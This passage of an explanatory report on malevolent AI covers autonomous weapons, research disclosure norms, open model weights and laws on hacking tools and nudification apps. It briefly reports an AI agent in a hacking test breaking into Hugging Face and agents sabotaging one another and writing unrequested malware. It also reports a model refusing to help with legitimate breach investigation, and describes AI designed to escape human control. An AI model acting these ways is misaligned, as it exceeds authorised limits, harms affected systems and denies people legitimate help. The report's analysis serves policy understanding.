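Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records. The reply and the officers' account agree that a tool of this kind existed and that people approved the attacks, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. They disagree about how much scrutiny the approval involved. If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of those people would have been on the list by mistake.

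Just Security reports that AI also automated or advised on parts of the targeting process in the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That seems right for cases like Gaza, because a rule that applied only to the missile would not cover the software used to suggest targets.

### Removing the human "at any time"

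Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that a person approved killings by military robots and drones, but that this was "not a technical limitation" and could end at any time. He was clearly right about some weapons, since the Harpy had worked without such approval for two decades. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a whole mission under supervision. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, so the approval requirement was a choice rather than a technical necessity.

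The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. The review can be waived for urgent military need. The Pentagon also requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it has deliberately left vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. In Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No report contradicts this, but the Pentagon hasn't directly confirmed it.

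These rules are easier to change than a law or a treaty. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. He also ordered it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or gave commanders less control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has since approved its own rules, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

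Yampolskiy's claim is too strong where the human operator does something the machine can't. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few objects to confuse. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. An army could remove the operator there now, but the weapon would often attack the wrong people, possibly including the army's own soldiers. Autonomous weapons can also fail because of hacking or unexpected surroundings.

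An army can also keep a human in the loop who exercises little judgement. If an officer approves a software recommendation in 20 seconds, the result may differ little from letting the software decide.

Suppliers may also impose limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. But a supplier's refusal hinders the military only until it finds another model, and the military can use open-weight models without a supplier's permission.

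### The new command and the Geneva talks

The United States is reorganising its forces around drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo dated 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin initial operations. The command would bring the services' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes.

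The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly. Many unmanned weapons have a pilot on the ground, so neither the mission nor the command's name is evidence that the United States has decided to let weapons choose their own targets. But one operator can steer only a limited number of drones, so a force with very large numbers of them will have a strong reason to give them more independence.

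International rules have developed more slowly. Countries began discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, and the UN later set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, but that countries had not decided whether it will be legally binding.

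Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only 3 voted against. That resolution called for more talks, which are much easier for countries to support than giving up a weapon.

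### Lawful defence or a case for a ban

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a system that can meet these requirements is as lawful as any other weapon. Some defensive systems must also be automatic, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. A country under attack might reasonably object to a ban that left its drones useless whenever the enemy jammed their control signals.

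The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it could wait until it was sure before firing, and it wouldn't kill out of anger or revenge.

Human judgement is fallible. Ramos describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised an attack on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by combining the information and pointing out contradictions, but that a person should still make the decision. His example is good evidence for giving commanders better advice, but weaker evidence that humans make better decisions than machines, because in this case the human was wrong.

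"Precise" can also mean either hitting the chosen target or choosing a lawful one. A drone that hits what it aims at 80% of the time may still aim at a farmer with a shovel. Bondar's figures for Ukraine measure hits. To support Arkin's argument, researchers would need to show that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers about who is a lawful target when the enemy is trying to deceive them.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. One argument is that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes, because it can't understand what it is doing. Another is that if nobody foresaw that a weapon would attack a particular crowd, it may be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, for much the same reason that criminal law struggles with trading software. Supporters of these weapons reply that the commander who activated the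 weapon remains responsible, which is more convincing when the risk was obvious.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a narrower ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with limits on the rest. It urged countries to act now to preserve meaningful human control in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the Geneva conference. Its approach would allow a ship to defend itself against missiles, and seems easier to justify than a total ban.

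Either kind of ban would be hard to verify. Whether a drone waits for approval may depend only on a software setting, which an inspector couldn't see by looking at the drone. A treaty could still discourage open sales and give soldiers a legal reason to refuse an order.

### Whether "malevolent" is the right word

If malevolent AI means any AI system designed to do harm, most weapons that contain AI qualify, including a drone that a country builds to destroy an invader's tanks. The definition is consistent, but it applies whether or not the harm is justified, and most people don't use "malevolent" that way.

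The makers of fast16 probably thought they were preventing a nuclear-armed Iran without a war, while Iranian engineers would have seen a foreign attack on their work. Both sides could agree that the makers designed it to do damage, so "built for harm" is a neutral description. Calling it malevolent requires a further judgement about the makers' reasons. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he writes that one community's well-made AI may look malevolent to another.

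The law of war offers a partial test of whether a weapon or attack is malevolent, because its rules are the same for every side. It prohibits weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, even if their makers mean well. It also prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, even with otherwise lawful weapons. A drone designed to kill members of an ethnic group would be malevolent by almost any standard, while one that attacks only warships might not be.

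Yampolskiy was particularly worried about systems that are "maximally unfriendly by design", and quoted the philosopher John Searle on robots that kill every human they recognise. No publicly known weapon fits that description. Such a robot would endanger its operators, and armies want weapons that spare their own soldiers.

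## Publishing hazardous research, releasing model weights, and the law

The makers of fast16 kept its purpose secret for about two decades, but academics who study malicious AI usually want to publish. In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that they should, because describing threats helps defenders. They also thought closed source code would help anyone building a malevolent AI. In 2015, Yampolskiy had written that very little could be done to prevent such systems until creating them was a crime. All three claims have proved partly right but too general.

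### Information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* is mostly about the harm that true information can do. He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." Three of his types matter most for research on malicious AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
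- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous without any details because it tells people what is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which tells an attacker which of many known facts is worth using.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's rule was to withhold details that would help criminals, unless the details were obvious or quickly fixable. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing the source code of a problem.

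This rule works fairly well for data hazards. It does little about attention hazards, because information that anyone could already find will often count as obvious. It also depends on what "fixable" means, since WannaCry disrupted hospitals even though a patch was available.

### When publication helps attackers

GPT-2 was the first big test of the argument from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the larger versions of the model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

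A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, and published the code so others could study the threat and build defences. Two master's students at Brown University made their own copy of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could easily do the same.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected that lessons from disclosing software flaws might not apply to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less.

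Misuse of AI often exploits human habits rather than software flaws. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by voice is a useful habit, and nobody can patch it. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

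Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a method published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths accused the computer security researcher who published the method of being irresponsible.

How much someone gains from publication depends on their ability. A leading government laboratory might have made the discovery anyway, and a complete novice can't use it. The people who gain most can apply the research but couldn't have produced it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Releasing finished code or a trained model extends this zone to less skilled people.

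They also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could point to the others to justify publishing. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field should decide.

They tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse for a significant share of AI research, but they left out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

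The argument has held up well for voice cloning, since people still struggle to recognise the fakes. It fits AI-assisted hacking less well, because most of those attacks exploit software flaws that developers can patch. Happe and colleagues report that after the makers of the web browser Firefox began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws, they identified 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

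But finding more flaws makes more work for defenders. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a networking tool in billions of devices, received so many worthless AI-written reports that they stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. The reports later improved, and the maintainers then spent hours a day on good ones.

Hacking agents also complicate responsible disclosure. A researcher who writes an exploit for one program can warn the program's maker and wait for a patch. Happe and colleagues point out that this is hardly possible with an agent that can attack many kinds of software, because there is no particular flaw to report and no single company to warn.

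### What researchers have withheld

Urbina and his co-authors withheld the new toxic structures that their drug-discovery software had proposed (the data, in Bostrom's terms) but described the reversal that produced them (the idea). They wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Publishing the idea was probably reasonable, since chemists and governments couldn't respond to a danger they had never heard of, and the idea is simple enough that others would have thought of it.

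Guan and colleagues in Toronto, who built an AI-driven worm, withheld more. They left out the name of the model, how the agent organised its reasoning and which tools it had. They told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing. They plan to release the test network publicly, and are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the worm. If this works, other specialists could check the results without the code becoming public. The team would still have to decide whom to trust, and any approved researcher could leak the code.

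On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's rule would support this decision. The methods would be useful to criminals, and they can't have been obvious if nobody had noticed the weaknesses until now. Switching to newer "post-quantum" standards would avoid the weaknesses, but organisations need a long time to replace the cryptography in all their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to replace theirs, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

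Anthropic had been much more open earlier in the year, when it described new attacks on two other cryptographic methods, one of them a weakened version of a widely used cipher. It said those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals little to exploit.

Even a short announcement is something of an idea hazard, because rivals learn from it that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Withholding the dates may help, since they could show other laboratories roughly how capable a model has to be. But saying nothing would have given organisations less reason to hurry. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for doing the research and warning people about the results, but not for publishing the methods.

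### Open code and open weights

Pistono and Yampolskiy based their case for open source partly on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. They argued that more people want to fix software than to abuse it, so letting everyone see the code should make it safer. They called closed software and hardware unethical, and welcomed the recent founding of OpenAI as "a promising step in the right direction". OpenAI later kept the weights of its leading models private.

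The principle applies less well to a model's weights. A programmer can read source code, notice a mistake and correct it, but nobody can read weights this way, so outsiders have to test the model instead. They can learn a lot from testing, and Microsoft's scanner for backdoors works only with access to the weights. But if the tests reveal a dangerous flaw, the maker can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

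Some of the best evidence for open weights comes from an accident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to solve a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Happe and colleagues report that Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate the break-in, but the model refused because of safeguards meant to stop attackers. Hugging Face needed help quickly and used an open-weight model instead.

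Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. In May 2026, American companies accounted for more than 52% of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and Chinese companies for more than 35%. These figures are a rough guide because they leave out people who go directly to a model's maker. Happe and colleagues also mention that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. A European hospital that relied on such a model for its security could lose access because of a US government decision.

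The case against open weights also became stronger in 2026, when the Toronto worm and some of that autumn's attackers used freely available models, whose developers couldn't monitor their use or ban accounts. Most people can't run the largest models at home, but the worm showed that a much smaller one can be enough.

Companies can also restrict a model's most dangerous abilities to people they trust. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. This gives some defenders a head start, but it doesn't help those without access, and it stops being useful once an open-weight model can do the same things. Several respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey doubted that even four months would be long enough.

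The 2016 worry was mainly about developers who hide what they are building. A company can address that by letting independent experts inspect its model, without letting everyone download it. Such inspections wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position, so they can't fully replace open weights.

A company can't take back model weights once it has released them, so caution makes most sense for a model that can do dangerous things no open-weight model can do yet. If people can already download a model that is nearly as capable, the new release adds little to what criminals can do, and honest users still benefit.

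### Laws against making hacking tools

Many countries already punished people for making harmful software when Yampolskiy wrote that creating malevolent AI was not yet a crime. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime calls for members to outlaw making or selling programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the maker or seller intends them to be used that way. It exempts tools for authorised security testing.

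Britain's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. It is an offence to make a program intending it to be used for hacking. Someone who supplies a program can be guilty even if they only believe it is likely to be used for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Nothing in the section excludes AI, so building an AI system intended to break into computers was already a crime in Britain in 2015.

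Proving intent is difficult because security testers and criminals use much the same tools. The ransomware PromptLock, for instance, turned out to be university research. Guidance for British prosecutors suggests considering, among other factors, whether a program has many legitimate users. A general-purpose language model easily passes that test, even if its maker knows that a few customers will misuse it.

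Governments have also tried to control exports. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled exports. According to Happe and colleagues, security researchers and companies protested that the rules would stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to apply the original wording, and the members later narrowed it.

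### Image generators and the EU ban

Lawmakers have gone further with AI that produces sexual images. In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating images of child sexual abuse. Under the bill as introduced, prosecutors would have to show that someone had made or adapted the tool for creating such images, but not that the accused planned to create any. Developers who test whether a model can produce abuse images also risk breaking the law, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers do this.

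The European Union banned products instead of creating a criminal offence. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent ("nudification" apps). The ban covers a company that puts such a system on the market if generating the material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

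The second situation matters because the authorities can test what the product does and don't have to prove what the company intended. The rule for users is narrower, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits them from using a system for the purpose of generating such material and does not cover accidental results.

| Law | Conduct | What the authorities must show about purpose |
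|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Making or supplying a hacking tool | The maker intended criminal use, or the supplier intended it or thought it likely |
| UK offence on image generators, as introduced in 2025 | Making, possessing or supplying one | Someone made or adapted the tool to create abuse images |
| EU ban, for companies | Putting a system on the market or into service | The system was meant to generate banned material, or foreseeably does so without adequate safeguards |
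| EU ban, for users | Using a system | The user was trying to generate banned material |

The regulation does not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Under it, what a company should do about reported misuse depends partly on how the company releases its system, including whether the release is open source. The foreseeability rule covers only results that people can get without "significant technical modification". It is unclear how hard an open-weight model's safeguards must be to remove before removing them counts as significant. Anyone who then offered the altered model as a nudification app would probably be covered, because generating the images would be the app's purpose.

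National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which might not put it out of business.

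On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but websites run from other countries will be hard to punish. This may be why the Commission also sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta, which are easy to find, have a lot to lose, and run app stores, a search engine and social networks that can lead people to these apps.

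### What the laws leave out

No country appears to have made creating a malevolent AI a crime in itself. Existing laws each cover a particular kind of harm, such as hacking, fraud or abuse images. Together, these laws cover more than Yampolskiy suggested. Someone in Britain who built an AI system to escape human control by breaking into other computers could probably be prosecuted under the Computer Misuse Act before the system had done anything. It is much less clear that building a system would be an offence if it was meant to gain power through persuasion and lawful business deals, as in some of Pistono and Yampolskiy's scenarios.

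The EU's rules also have gaps. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and systems developed only for scientific research. Happe and colleagues think a research tool might lose its exemption if its makers released it as open source, but this is uncertain.

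Making something a crime doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. The United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya, but Russia will not hand them over, and nobody has publicly identified the operator behind JadePuffer. But companies have closed accounts and fixed software without waiting for a new law, so Yampolskiy was too pessimistic about what people could do in the meantime.

Laws that depend on intent are least useful when no person intended the harm. When Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another in a laboratory test, they wrote malware that nobody had asked for. If something similar happened on a company's real network, prosecutors might find no one who meant to make a hacking tool. A rule like the EU's nudification ban, which is based on foreseeable results and missing safeguards, would suit such a case better, but the ban itself covers only sexual material.
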